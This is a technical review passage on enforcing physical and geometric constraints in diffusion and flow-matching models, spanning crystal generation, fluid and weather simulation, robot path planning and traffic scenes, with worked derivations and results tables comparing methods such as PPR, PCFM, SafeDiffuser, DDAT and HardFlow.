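Some of the loss may be unavoidable. If most conceivable kagome crystals are unstable, even a perfect sampler of the constrained distribution would produce mostly unstable ones. The task fixes the pattern, the magnetic element and the distance between atoms, and some of these combinations may have no stable solution. The stability classifier was trained on other materials and may also misjudge unusual crystals. But the enforcement method and the network matter too, because 33.1% of crystals with the triangular pattern passed the checks with AtomSteer and only 2.5% with SCIGEN.

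Even with these losses, enforcing the pattern is far more efficient than waiting for it to appear by chance. In 1,000 attempts, FlowMM alone produced one kagome crystal that passed the checks, while SCIGEN produced 80 and AtomSteer 109. But the pattern often doesn't survive. When Cai and colleagues let the atoms and the cell relax, only about a tenth of the kagome attempts settled into a valid crystal that contained the pattern.

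Lou and Ganose found a similar trade-off for symmetry. Templates absent from the training data rarely led to metastable crystals, while templates that occurred more than 1,000 times rarely led to new ones. Keeping only templates between these extremes, with four to six independent atoms, raised the share of metastable, unique and new crystals from 11.92% to 18.20%. Novelty rose from 55.8% to 74.6%, but the metastable share fell from 41.9% to 35.1%. After relaxation, 23.8% of the crystals from the filtered templates met all three criteria, slightly more than for Crystalite, so filtering the templates offset the disadvantage of built-in symmetry on this measure.

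Relaxing the constraint itself can also help. Okabe and colleagues added a version of SCIGEN that holds the pattern fixed early in the run and then gradually releases it, so that atoms can move to chemically reasonable distances while the overall arrangement remains. This gives up the exact pattern in the hope of a more stable crystal. Several of the same researchers also worked on CrysVCD, which filters proposed compositions for charge balance before diffusion begins. Winn (2026) writes in *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* that CrysVCD could reduce the time and money spent on screening out unusable designs.

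## Fluid flow and weather: obeying the equations without distorting the statistics

People usually need many generated samples. A forecaster uses them to estimate how likely a storm is, and an engineer uses them to find the typical load on a structure. These estimates will be wrong if calm flows are too common in the set, even if every sample obeys the equations. The equations also vary in how hard they are to enforce. Incompressibility is linear and has an exact projection, while many other laws of fluid motion are nonlinear and need a numerical solver.

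### Removing the divergence from a flow

A velocity field gives the speed and direction of the fluid at every point. Its divergence, ∇·u, measures how much more fluid leaves a small volume than enters it, and in an incompressible fluid it is zero everywhere. Suppose a model generates a field v with some divergence. The Helmholtz–Hodge decomposition splits v into two parts:

v = u + ∇φ, with ∇·u = 0

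Taking the divergence of both sides eliminates u and leaves ∇·v = Δφ, which is Poisson's equation. Solving it gives φ, and subtracting ∇φ from v leaves the divergence-free part u.

This u is also the nearest divergence-free field. If the domain is periodic or no fluid crosses its walls, integration by parts gives ∫u·∇φ = −∫φ·(∇·u) = 0, so the two parts are perpendicular. By Pythagoras' theorem, any divergence-free field w then satisfies

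‖v − w‖² = ‖u − w‖² + ‖∇φ‖²

which is smallest when w = u. Subtracting ∇φ is therefore a projection, and it is linear and exact.

In a periodic domain, one can write the field as a sum of waves and project each wave separately. For a wave with direction k and amplitude v̂,

û = v̂ − k·(k·v̂)/‖k‖²

With k = (1, 2) and v̂ = (3, 1), both k·v̂ and ‖k‖² equal 5, so û = (2, −1), which is perpendicular to k, as zero divergence requires.

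In *Learning Flow Distributions via Projection-Constrained Diffusion on Manifolds*, Trupin, Ghosh and Jangid (2026) compared this projection with a training penalty equal to the squared divergence of the clean estimate. They trained their models on 20,000 simulated two-dimensional flows on a 32-by-32 grid, half of them with obstacles. The projection acts on the noisy state after each of 200 sampling steps. Velocity error is the distance from the known solution for the same conditions.

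| Method | Divergence, periodic | Velocity error, periodic | Divergence, obstacles | Velocity error, obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion | 0.0033 | 0.0206 | 0.090 | 0.137 |
| Penalty in training | 0.0021 | 0.0151 | 0.093 | 0.142 |
| Projection at every step | 0.0005 | 0.0493 | 0.045 | 0.089 |
| Both | 0.0004 | 0.0480 | 0.043 | 0.084 |

Trupin and colleagues call the projected samples exactly divergence-free, but they measured nonzero divergence in them. Around obstacles, projection only halved the divergence and cut the flow through solid boundaries by about a quarter. For these flows, they solve Poisson's equation with Jacobi iterations, which converge slowly, so the solver may have stopped too early. In the periodic case, the remaining divergence may arise because the projection and the measurement use slightly different grid formulas for it.

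In periodic flow, projection more than doubled the velocity error. The increase must come from projecting during sampling, because the true field is divergence-free and so, by the Pythagorean formula, projecting a finished sample can only bring it closer to the truth. In two dimensions, each wave has two components and the projection removes one of them, which removes half of the noise from a noisy state. The network was trained on states with all of their noise, and this mismatch probably explains at least part of the error. Training with the penalty and projecting once at the end would presumably have been the best choice for periodic flow, with no divergence and a velocity error of at most 0.0151, but this combination was not tested.

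### Applying an equation to an average

Nonlinear equations cause a further problem because the clean estimate is an average, and an average of solutions to a nonlinear equation is generally not a solution. One example is Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of a fluid, which is nonlinear because it multiplies the velocity by its own slope.

Suppose a wind blows at speed 1 either east (x = 1) or west (x = −1), so that x² = 1. The residual R(x) = x² − 1 measures the violation. If both directions are equally likely given the noisy state, the correct clean estimate is 0. Its residual is −1, although every plausible sample has a residual of 0. In general,

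R(E[x₀ | xₜ]) ≠ E[R(x₀) | xₜ]

and this difference is known as the Jensen gap. The two sides are equal if R is linear. *A Score-based Generative Solver for PDE-constrained Inverse Problems with Complex Priors* (2024) points out that the gap also disappears as the noise goes to zero, because only one clean sample then remains plausible.

*Physics-Informed Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced the standard physics loss, PIDM, which adds the squared residual of the clean estimate to the denoising loss:

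‖D(xₜ) − x₀‖² + λ·‖R(D(xₜ))‖²

In the wind example with λ = 1, the expected loss is D² + (D² − 1)² plus a constant. It is smallest at D = ±0.71, so even a perfectly trained network would favour one direction without any evidence for it. The sampler computes the score from the clean estimate, so the score is wrong too. *Softly Constrained Denoisers for Diffusion Models* (Yeom Song, Rissanen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, the penalty shifts the best clean estimate away from the true mean by −λ·(∇R)ᵀR and always worsens a standard bound on how well the model fits the data.

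*Physics-Informed Distillation of Diffusion Models for PDE-Constrained Generation* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2025) reports this effect on simulated Stokes flow, where adding the physics loss significantly increased the denoising loss. The paper also tests guidance on a two-dimensional distribution with a known score, which rules out training errors. Guidance was least accurate at intermediate noise levels, and the samples missed the required value of the constrained coordinate. Although fixing a coordinate is a linear constraint, the error arises because guidance uses the squared violation, and squaring the average violation gives a different result from averaging the squared violations.

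A common remedy is to give the equation little weight while the noise is high. *PILD* (2026) instead evaluates the equation on a sample from a short deterministic sampling run, which is closer to a real sample than the average is. Zhang, Wang and Zou avoid the average. They train an ordinary diffusion model, record which noise leads to which sample, and train a second network to map the noise to the sample in one step, with a penalty on its actual output. This is still soft enforcement, and they say they have only empirical evidence that the distribution is right.

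### Why a physics loss favours some flows over others

Physics losses can also distort the statistics in a way that has nothing to do with averaging. *Characterizing and Mitigating Distributional Bias in Physics-Informed Generative Models* shows that the residual reacts much more strongly to prediction errors around some solutions than around others. Let x₀ be the correct solution, y another solution, and δ a random error with mean zero. The combined loss prefers predictions around y if

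λ·E[‖R(x₀ + δ)‖² − ‖R(y + δ)‖²] > ‖y − x₀‖²

Suppose the two solutions are 0.1 apart and typical errors are also 0.1. If an error grows tenfold in the residual near x₀ but keeps its size near y, any λ above about 0.01 makes the wrong solution preferable.

The paper calls this preference "avoidance", or "leakage" if y never occurs in the data. In Burgers' equation, the residual is most sensitive where the velocity changes abruptly, so I expect the penalty to favour flows with gentler fronts. That would be a serious bias for anyone studying shocks. The equation for a wave moving at constant speed is linear and its residual is equally sensitive everywhere, so avoidance does not occur.

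The proposed fix measures the sensitivity at the true sample instead of the prediction. With J(x₀) for the matrix of derivatives of R at x₀, the penalty becomes

‖J(x₀)·(D − x₀)‖² / (‖J(x₀)‖² + γ)

where γ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Moving towards a less sensitive solution no longer lowers this penalty. Some bias can remain, however. If several clean samples are plausible and their sensitivities differ, the best prediction is a weighted mean of them, whereas the score requires the plain mean.

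### Corrections during sampling

Some samplers treat the equation as a measurement with Gaussian error of small standard deviation s, which gives a push of −R·∇R/s², where R is the violation. When R = 0.1 and s = 0.001, the push is 100,000 times the gradient of R, so an ordinary sampling step overshoots badly. A larger s makes the sampler stable but allows larger violations.

Physics-Constrained Flow Matching (PCFM), which Utkarsh and colleagues published in 2025, uses a solver instead. Kolli, Xenakis and colleagues (2026), in *SNAP-FM*, describe the procedure. Time τ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (data), u₀ is the starting noise, and h(u) = 0 is the constraint. Each step does the following:

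1. Follow the current velocity in a straight line to τ = 1, which gives a guess at the finished sample.
2. Replace the guess with the nearest u₁ that satisfies h(u₁) = 0.
3. Move to the point u₀ + τ′·(u₁ − u₀) on the line from the starting noise to u₁, where τ′ is the next time.

The full method can also apply a penalised correction after these steps. The solver works only on guesses at a clean sample, where the equation makes sense, and the last step returns the corrected sample. PCFM therefore satisfies nonlinear constraints to within the solver's tolerance if the solver succeeds. But the early guesses are averages, and the solution nearest to an average may not be a typical sample, so the method does not guarantee that its samples follow the right distribution.

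*MintFlow* (2026) makes the smallest change to an intermediate state needed for the unmodified flow to end at a feasible sample. It reports that this preserves the original distribution substantially better than other constrained methods.

### Predict, project, renoise

Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe designed Predict-Project-Renoise (PPR) with the constrained distribution as its explicit target. Let c(x) be a violation measure that is zero for feasible samples. At every noise level, PPR goes through three steps:

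1. Predict: take an ordinary sampling step, which gives the noisy state xₜ.
2. Project: adjust xₜ with a numerical optimiser until the denoiser's output has as small a violation c(D(xₜ)) as possible.
3. Renoise: take that output and add fresh noise at the current level.

The sampler repeats the last two steps M times before it lowers the noise.

The projection changes the noisy state but measures the constraint violation in the denoiser's clean estimate. Suppose the constraint fixes the weather at noon. Correcting the clean estimate directly would change only the noon map, leaving a jump between it and the maps for 11 a.m. and 1 p.m. A correction made through the denoiser also adjusts the neighbouring hours, because the denoiser has learned that weather changes smoothly. The optimiser needs gradients through the network, so the constraint must be differentiable and the method takes extra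 computation.

The theory behind PPR concerns an ideal version of the last two steps, which draws a clean sample at random from the feasible ones that could have produced xₜ, then adds noise. If xₜ already has the correct distribution, the clean sample follows the constrained distribution, and adding noise gives the correct distribution for xₜ again. Gaussian noise can move a state anywhere, so no other distribution stays unchanged, and repeating the two steps leads to the correct one from any starting point. The proof assumes that the feasible set has positive probability. The probability of satisfying an equation exactly is zero, so the result applies to equations only with a small tolerance.

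PPR can't make this random draw, so it uses the single sample that the optimiser finds. In the wind example, the ideal step would choose east or west with the right odds, while PPR takes whichever direction the optimiser reaches from the current state. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe bound the resulting error by

rᴹ·(initial distance) + Δ/(1 − r)

Here r is the factor by which one round shrinks the distance between two states, and Δ is the largest error from replacing the random draw with a single sample. With r = 0.5, four rounds reduce the first term to a sixteenth, but the second term stays at 2Δ after any number of rounds. The bound assumes that r is below 1. Measurements on two-dimensional data support this assumption, but it fails at any point where a tiny change in xₜ makes the optimiser jump to a different solution.

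### Tests on curves and chaotic waves

The two-dimensional tests used two distributions, each with 12 random constraints of the form f(x) = 0. A sample counted as feasible if f(x) was within about 0.002 of zero.

The larger test used the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which produces chaotic waves in one dimension. The diffusion model learned from 65,536 simulated trajectories, each with 128 positions and 128 times. The constraint required the sine of the wave height to match a reference trajectory at three times, with a typical error of at most 0.001 per value, but did not enforce the equation itself. The equation is deterministic, so a good sample should also match the reference at all other times.

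| Method | How it enforces the rule | Feasible, 2D | Feasible, waves | Error, waves | Jump score (ideal is 1) | Time, waves (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | Projection through the denoiser | 79.0% | 82.7% | 0.50 | 1.8 | 80 |
| Trust Sampling | Limited steps through the denoiser | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.61 | 2.0 | 398 |
| MMPS | Guidance | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.83 | 19.3 | 307 |
| DPS | Guidance | 1.0% | 0.0% | 1.09 | 17.1 | 26 |
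| PDM | Projection without the denoiser | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.14 | 4.5 | 296 |
| HDC | Projection without the denoiser | 30.3% | 0.0% | 1.15 | 4.4 | 50 |
| CPS | Projection without the denoiser | 31.6% | 0.0% | 1.18 | 4.5 | 51 |

PPR clearly did best on the waves, but its lead in two dimensions was narrower than the feasibility rates suggest. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe mixed generated points with reference points and counted how often neighbours came from different sets, which should happen half the time. PPR and HDC both scored 0.375 and CPS scored 0.373, so the three matched the constrained distribution about equally well.

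*Generative AI in Turbulence* warns against drawing broad conclusions from success on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, because three-dimensional turbulence has rough velocity fields and frequent extreme events that this equation lacks. The review also criticises point-by-point error, the measure used in the table, because it mostly reflects the large, slow motions and misses rare events at small scales.

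### Why "hard" methods scored near zero

PDM, the projected diffusion model that matched the exact porosity in every microstructure image, satisfied the rule here in only 0.8% of cases. Its proof covers only convex sets. The porosity constraint falls outside that proof, but a sorting procedure could compute the projection exactly. Here the projection relied on a general-purpose optimiser, which can stall. For example, the sine peaks at a wave height of π/2, where its slope is zero, so the gradient does not indicate which way to move.

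This rule also has an exact projection, which moves each observed value to the nearest number with the right sine. Applying it at the end would have made every method in the table 100% feasible, so the low rates reflect the choice of solver more than any limit of projection. The jumps are a more serious problem, and an exact projection of only the observed values would not remove them.

The difficulty of the constraint also matters. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe also report average satisfaction rates over three constraints, two of which involve only one time and are easier. PDM averages 56.9% and PPR 86.9%. If the three constraints are weighted equally, PDM satisfied the two easier ones in about 85% of cases and PPR in about 89%.

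PPR's rate depends on how long its optimiser runs. In a separate test on the waves, it rose from 33.3% with two optimiser steps per projection to 87.2% with eight and 95.9% with 32, while the time grew from 39 to 305 seconds. More steps would not have helped CPS, HDC or PDM as much, because their projections converge quickly, often on unrealistic samples. When PPR corrected the clean estimate directly rather than through the denoiser, none of its wave samples were feasible. It diverged without renoising.

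### A weather model with 74 million numbers per state

The largest test used Appa, a latent diffusion model that generates 24 hours of global weather. Each hourly state contains about 74 million numbers (1,440 × 721 × 71). The constraint required the decoded weather at noon to match ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. For each of four dates, Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe generated 32 samples per method, which took about two hours with PPR.

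| Error of the average forecast | PPR | MMPS | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (K) | 1.40 | 1.54 | 3.00 |
| East–west wind (m/s) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 3.72 |
| Sea-level pressure (Pa) | 111 | 141 | 636 |

PPR was the most accurate, but its samples were too similar to each other. In a well-calibrated set of forecasts, the ratio of the samples' spread to the error of their average is 1. For temperature, the ratio was 0.59 with PPR and 0.75 with MMPS, and PPR's ratio was also further below 1 for the other four variables. Replacing the random draw with a single sample could well cause this. PPR is the better choice for a single best estimate, but MMPS might be better for estimating the probability of a storm.

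The constraint here is again an observation, so the test does not establish whether the generated weather conserves mass or energy.

### When the equation is wrong

All of this assumes that the constraint is correct, but observations contain errors, and so do equations with a badly measured coefficient.

Yeom Song and colleagues put the equation into the denoiser as advice that the network can ignore. If D₀ is the output of an ordinary network and σ the noise level, their softly constrained denoiser is

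D(xₜ) = D₀(xₜ) − γ·σ²·∇‖R(D₀(xₜ))‖

A small additional network sets γ, the strength of the correction. Training uses the ordinary denoising loss with no penalty. The network learns to use the correction where following the equation improves the estimate, and can learn to turn it off where the equation contradicts the data.

They first tested this on points from a unit circle, with the circle as the constraint. They then flattened the right half of the data onto a vertical line through the centre but left the constraint unchanged. The distance from the true distribution (×1,000) was 3.3 for ordinary diffusion, 2.4 for the softly constrained denoiser and 33.8 for PIDM, which put no points on the line. Exact projection would also have failed, because it moves each sample to the nearest point on the circle. For every point on the line except the centre, that is the top or the bottom of the circle,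 so half of the samples would have piled up there.

A more realistic test used Darcy flow, the slow flow of a fluid through a porous material. The true source strength was 10, but the constraint used values from 7.5 to 15. The table gives the average violation of the correct equation and the negative log-likelihood, which measures the fit to held-out data. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Violation, source 10 (correct) | Violation, source 15 | Fit, source 10 | Fit, source 15 |
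|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion | 0.157 | 0.157 | −10.5 | −10.5 |
| Guidance | 0.139 | 0.139 | −10.3 | −10.3 |
| PIDM | 0.025 | 0.205 | −3.7 | −3.5 |
| Softly constrained denoiser | 0.106 | 0.105 | −8.4 | −5.8 |

PIDM had a quarter of the softly constrained denoiser's violation when the equation was correct, but it did worse than a model trained without any equation when the equation was wrong. The softly constrained denoiser had about the same violation with either equation, though it fit the data much worse than ordinary diffusion did. It did better on the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves, reducing the violation from 0.035 to about 0.024 with almost no loss of fit, even when the wave number in the constraint was very noisy.

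Yeom Song and colleagues compared their method with penalties and guidance but not with projection. The argument against exact enforcement still holds, because a sampler that enforces a source strength of 15 exactly will produce that value in every sample. But this argument applies only to the doubtful parts of a constraint. An engineer could enforce conservation of mass exactly and either learn the source strength from the data or allow a range of values for it. The softly constrained denoiser does not guarantee that any sample satisfies the equation, and Yeom Song and colleagues say that users who need exact satisfaction must correct the samples afterwards.

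### The cost of repeated solving

For a nonlinear equation, the projection can take up most of the sampling time. In each round, the solver approximates the constraints by linear ones and solves a large system of linear equations. Solving for 32 samples of 100 × 100 values together involves 320,000 unknowns, and the full matrix would take about 410 gigabytes in single precision. But nearly all of its entries are zero, because the samples are independent and most physical laws only link neighbouring points. SNAP-FM speeds up PCFM by storing and processing only the nonzero entries, preferably on a GPU.

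Kolli and colleagues compared complete sampling runs, usually of 32 samples, and stopped any run after six hours.

| Constraints | SNAP-FM, GPU | SNAP-FM, CPU | Standard solver (Ipopt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat: starting state, total heat | 12 s | 14 s | 183 s |
| Heat: the same plus equation and energy | 110 s | 3,501 s | not finished |
| Burgers: boundaries, total mass | 154 s | 110 s | 1,177 s |
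| Burgers: starting state, mass, local flow | 39 s | 2,049 s | not finished |
| Navier–Stokes, two samples only | 46 s | 118 s | 59 s |

The solvers stop at a tolerance of 0.00001, and the remaining violations were mostly smaller than 0.0001, so "exact" enforcement here means this level of precision. For Navier–Stokes, two small samples, each with 50 maps of 16 by 16 points, still took 46 seconds, only slightly less than with the standard solver.

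One of the Navier–Stokes constraints also seems to be the wrong equation. It keeps the total squared vorticity (a measure of how much the fluid rotates) at its starting value. But the simulated fluid is viscous and driven by an external force. Viscosity reduces this total and the force can raise or lower it, so it stays constant only if the two effects cancel. The solver satisfied this constraint to within 0.000001, so the samples are wrong to the extent that the true total changes. Kolli and colleagues measured speed and constraint errors but not how well the samples matched the training data, so their results would not reveal the problem.

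Solving less often also saves time. Trupin and Xue's adaptive schedule uses trial runs to set how large a violation must be to trigger a projection. With 100 steps and 25 projections left, for example, it projects if the current violation is among the largest quarter of those expected in the remaining steps. For the same number of solves, the adaptive schedule recovered 71.2% of the benefit of projecting at every step, compared with 51.4% for evenly spaced projections. The advantage shrinks when violations are spread evenly over the run.

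They tested the schedule on geometric problems and planned paths, not on fluids. They compared it with projecting at every step, which was itself a poor reference in periodic flow. *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows* (2026) aims to avoid per-step optimisation altogether. For PPR, skipping projections may not be worth the computation it saves. In preliminary tests, Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe found that projecting at only some steps led to larger violations and a worse match with the constrained distribution.

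## Robot and vehicle motion: what a safety guarantee covers

A diffusion planner generates a robot's path as a list of waypoints, often with a speed and a motor command for each, and removes noise from the whole list at once. In a standard test where a ball rolls through a maze, a plan has 384 waypoints with six numbers each, so one sample has 2,304 numbers. The planner learns from demonstrations and can imitate several routes to the same goal. The robot often carries out only the first part of a plan, then measures its new position and plans again.

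A nearly correct plan can still cause a crash. *New method enables AI for safety-critical situations* (Zewe, 2026) gives the example of a robot on a crowded factory floor whose almost correct path runs into a co-worker. Several methods now come with a proof that every waypoint of the finished plan satisfies the constraints. The proof covers only the plan, so a robot that carries it out can still hit something.

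### A barrier condition for every waypoint

Control engineers often describe safety with a control barrier function b, which is zero or positive in safe positions and negative in unsafe ones. A controller limits how fast b can fall, and the limit tightens as b approaches zero, so a machine that starts in a safe position stays in safe positions.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDiffuser*, apply this idea to the denoising process instead of the robot's motion. Waypoints move across the map as the noise disappears, and SafeDiffuser steers that movement. If a waypoint at x moves with velocity ν during denoising, it must satisfy

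∇b(x)·ν + ε·(b(x) − γ) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which b changes. A waypoint far from any obstacle may move closer to one, but a waypoint inside an obstacle must move out, and ε sets how quickly. The small positive margin γ puts the target slightly beyond the obstacle's edge.

An ordinary denoising step would give the waypoint some velocity ν₀. SafeDiffuser replaces it with the closest velocity ν that satisfies the condition, found by minimising ‖ν − ν₀‖². The objective is quadratic and the condition is linear in ν, even when the obstacle is curved, so this is a quadratic program that standard solvers can handle.

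Suppose the obstacle is a disc of radius 1 around the origin, with b = x₁² + x₂² − 1. A waypoint at (0.5, 0) has b = −0.75 and gradient (1, 0). With ε = 1 and γ = 0.01, the values used in the maze test, the waypoint must move right at a velocity of at least 0.76. If the denoiser proposes (0.2, 0.3), the quadratic program changes this to (0.76, 0.3).

The condition makes the shortfall γ − b shrink at least as fast as e^(−εt), where t is the elapsed denoising time. In the example, the shortfall starts at 0.76 and drops to 0.01 by t = 4.3, when b is zero and the waypoint is safe. Without the margin, the waypoint could keep approaching the edge without ever reaching it. Xiao and colleagues prove that all waypoints are safe by the end of the run if γ is at least as large as the remaining shortfall. With a run length of 256, even a tiny γ is enough.

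The proof treats denoising as continuous motion, but a computer denoises in separate steps. The difference matters little for the disc, because b curves upwards and the linear approximation underestimates it. For a rule such as "stay inside this round room", the approximation overestimates b, and a large step can end outside the room. Gadginmath and colleagues' narrowing tube, which also uses barrier functions, has a proof for separate steps.

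The theorem also assumes that some velocity satisfies the condition at every step. At the centre of the disc, the gradient is zero, so no velocity satisfies the condition, and close to the centre the required velocity is very large. Two overlapping obstacles can require movements in opposite directions. The function b must also be a known, differentiable formula, which Xiao and colleagues list as a limitation because planners may not have one.

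### Waypoints stuck at an obstacle's edge

The strict version of SafeDiffuser can leave waypoints stuck on the wrong side of an obstacle. Early in denoising, the waypoints are scattered at random, and once a waypoint is outside an obstacle, the condition prevents it from entering. Suppose the finished path should pass above the disc, but one waypoint starts below it. The denoiser pulls that waypoint upwards until it reaches the disc's lower edge, where it stays while its neighbours settle above the disc. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap. Every waypoint of such a plan is safe, but the straight line between the stuck waypoint and its neighbour runs through the obstacle.

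Two variants postpone strict enforcement. The relaxed version lets waypoints violate the condition but penalizes them for it, and in the maze test enforcement becomes strict for the last ten denoising steps. The time-varying version lets each obstacle grow from a point to its full size during denoising. In the maze test, the growth formula ends at 99.3% of the required level, so the theorem does not quite apply, although the measured paths cleared the full-size obstacles.

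The maze test added two obstacles absent from the training data, an ellipse and a more box-like shape. The table gives the lowest value of b in 100 runs, where −1 is the centre of an obstacle. The score is higher when the ball reaches the goal sooner. The SafeDiffuser rows use a closed-form solution of the quadratic program.

| Method | Lowest b, ellipse | Lowest b, box-like shape | Score | Seconds per denoising step | Runs with a trap |
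|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion | −0.983 | −0.894 | 1.598 | 0.006 | not reported |
| Clipping the path | −0.0000001 | −0.759 | 1.577 | 0.024 | not reported |
| Guidance | −0.789 | −0.979 | 0.384 | 0.053 | not reported |
| SafeDiffuser, strict | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.536 | 0.007 | 100% |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.544 | 0.007 | 36% |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.588 | 0.007 | 48% |

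All three versions kept the ball out of both obstacles with little change in the score. Guidance did badly on both avoidance and score. It pushed waypoints only when they were already in or near an obstacle, which disrupted the plan without making the path avoid the obstacles. The relaxed and time-varying versions reduced the problem of trapped waypoints, but still left at least one in more than a third of runs.

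The closed-form solution adds about 0.001 seconds per step, or a quarter of a second over a 256-step plan. It considers only the two most violated constraints at each step, which may not be enough in a cluttered room. A general solver can include all the constraints but takes about 0.106 seconds per step, or 27 seconds per plan. Xiao and colleagues found that correcting only the last step could leave violations and that three steps were enough. Using the general solver for just the last ten steps reduced the average time to 0.011 seconds per step.

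SafeDiffuser also kept a simulated two-legged walker from hitting a low roof, while the walker's score fell from 0.346 to 0.321. In a test with a robot arm, joint limits raised the average reward from 0.650 to 0.800, possibly because they kept the arm from hitting itself. Some of these constraints depended on speed. For example, the faster the walker's head was rising, the further below the roof it had to stay.

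### Paths that the robot can follow

A path can avoid every obstacle and still be impossible for a robot to follow. Legged robots and quadcopters have fewer motors than positions and speeds to control, so from any given state they can reach only a thin set of next states. A diffusion model almost never generates a state exactly in this set, for the same reason it misses other equality constraints.

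Suppose a cart can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s² and plans in steps of 0.1 seconds. If it starts at position 0 with a speed of 1 m/s, after one step it will be at about 0.1 metres, with a speed between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s. It therefore can't follow a plan that puts it at 0.15 metres with a speed of 1.05 m/s after that step. The nearest state it can reach has the planned speed of 1.05 m/s but a position of about 0.1 metres.

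*DDAT* (Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) makes this correction with a simulator, so it needs no formula for the robot's motion. It simulates every extreme combination of motor commands from the current state and treats any weighted average of the resulting states as reachable. It then replaces the next planned state with the closest such average and continues from there to the following waypoint. The approximation is poor when a foot hits the ground, because the sudden contact force can leave gaps between the states the robot can reach.

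Correcting one waypoint at a time can also make the path diverge from the plan, because the closest feasible state at one step may be a bad starting point for the next. In one example, the corrected path of a simulated one-legged hopper diverged although a feasible path existed very close to the original plan. The most consistent version of DDAT therefore generates motor commands along with the states. A small network adjusts each command to bring the robot nearer to the planned next state, and the simulator computes where the robot ends up. The resulting path is exactly feasible in the simulator, but the correction does not check for obstacles, so it could move a safe path into one.

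Bouvier and colleagues ran the plans open-loop, so the robot carried out each whole plan without replanning. With DDAT, the survival rate rose from 50% to 72% for the hopper, from 58% to 86% for a two-legged walker and from 65% to 87% for a quadcopter. Training with the correction had no clear benefit over applying it only during sampling.

DDAT was also tested on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree GO2, which had to walk three metres without leaving a corridor one metre wide.

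| Result on the real robot | Plain diffusion | DDAT |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal line | 10 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Left the corridor | 16 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Fell or locked up | 4 of 30 | 2 of 30 |

Each model's 30 trials cover only three plans, run ten times each, so they are better evidence about those plans than about the methods in general. Both models had a survival rate of 100% on this robot in simulation, but on the real machine their results differed widely, and DDAT still failed in 7 of 30 trials. Bouvier and colleagues name the assumption of a perfect simulator as a limitation.

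### Traffic scenes and corrections that do not last

Traffic models generate the movements of many vehicles together. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2024) built one, SceneDiffuser, at the self-driving company Waymo to test driving software in simulation. A collision between generated cars ruins a test but doesn't injure anyone, so realism matters as much as strict validity. SceneDiffuser corrects the scene during sampling, whereas fine-tuning on complete sampling runs, described earlier, improves validity in traffic by changing the network.

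At every denoising step, a function edits the estimate of the clean sample so that vehicles do not overlap, and the sampler continues from the edited version. The method is modelled on dynamic thresholding, which keeps pixel values in range. It works with any rule for which someone can write such a function and needs no gradient.

Jiang and colleagues found that whether a correction lasts depends on how it is made. If two cars overlap for half a second, the correction can shift only the overlapping waypoints, but this puts a kink in the path that the next denoising step tends to straighten. Moving one car's entire path sideways changes much more of the scene but leaves a path that the network treats as normal, so the correction survives. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues saw a similar effect in proteins, where the network reversed most of each small correction.

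Editing only the finished scene also removed the overlaps but left unrealistic layouts. Editing at every step raised the score for realistic collision behaviour from 0.692 to 0.841, close to the 0.875 of recorded traffic, and the overall realism score from 0.516 to 0.558. These scores compare the statistics of generated and recorded scenes, so they are not collision rates. A larger model without edits gave much of the same benefit, scoring 0.794 and 0.549.

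### When to enforce, and on what

Researchers disagree about when during sampling a constraint should apply. Xiao and colleagues prefer to correct every step, so that waypoints far from an obstacle can adapt too. Projected diffusion also corrects every step, and it found collision-free paths on both of its test maps. *HardFlow*, a September 2026 paper from MIT, argues that only the finished plan has to be safe, because forcing noisy intermediate plans to avoid obstacles rules out good routes too early.

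HardFlow begins with an optimal control problem. At each moment, HardFlow adds a push u to the velocity that a flow matching model has learned. The aim is to minimise

C(x₁) + (λ/2)·∫‖u‖² dτ, subject to h(x₁) ≤ 0

Here x₁ is the finished plan and h(x₁) ≤ 0 is the constraint. C is a cost such as the length of the path, and λ penalises large departures from what the model would have done. Solving the whole problem at once would require optimising every step together through the neural network. HardFlow solves a simpler problem at each step, with time τ running from 0 (noise) to 1 (plan):

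1. Take an ordinary step along the velocity to the next time τ′.
2. From there, estimate the clean plan x̄ and the noise n that it came from.
3. Find the plan x̂ that satisfies h(x̂) ≤ 0 and minimises C(x̂) + λ·τ′²·‖x̂ − x̄‖²/(2Δτ), where Δτ is the length of the step.
4. Move to τ′·x̂ + (1 − τ′)·n.

At the last step, τ′ is 1 and the noise term is zero, so the finished plan is x̂, which satisfies the constraint. As with projection, this guarantee holds only if a feasible plan exists and the solver finds one.

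If there is no cost C, line 3 projects the clean estimate, which is the forecast of the finished plan, onto the feasible set. HardFlow therefore enforces the constraint at intermediate steps too, but applies it to this forecast instead of the noisy plan. PCFM does nearly the same for physical equations, except that it returns to the actual starting noise. In practice, HardFlow skips enforcement during the first half of the steps, when the forecasts are still poor.

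The table shows how often the robot completed its task without a collision in 50 trials. In one task, a robot arm had to weave around pillars and obstacles that were not in its training data. The other task was the maze. The constraints also included an equation for the robot's motion, fitted to the training data.

| Method | What it corrects | Safe, arm | Seconds per plan, arm | Safe, maze | Seconds per plan, maze |
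|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flow matching | Nothing | 6% | 0.06 | 2% | 0.08 |
| Guidance with penalties | Soft push only | 18% | 0.99 | 88% | 6.7 |
| Projection at every step | Noisy plan | 46% | 0.35 | 22% | 10.4 |
| Projection in the second half | Noisy plan | 76% | 0.24 | 30% | 6.2 |
| Gradually tightened constraint | Noisy plan | 10% | 0.12 | 0% | 4.1 |
| HardFlow | Clean estimate | 100% | 0.19 | 100% | 4.1 |

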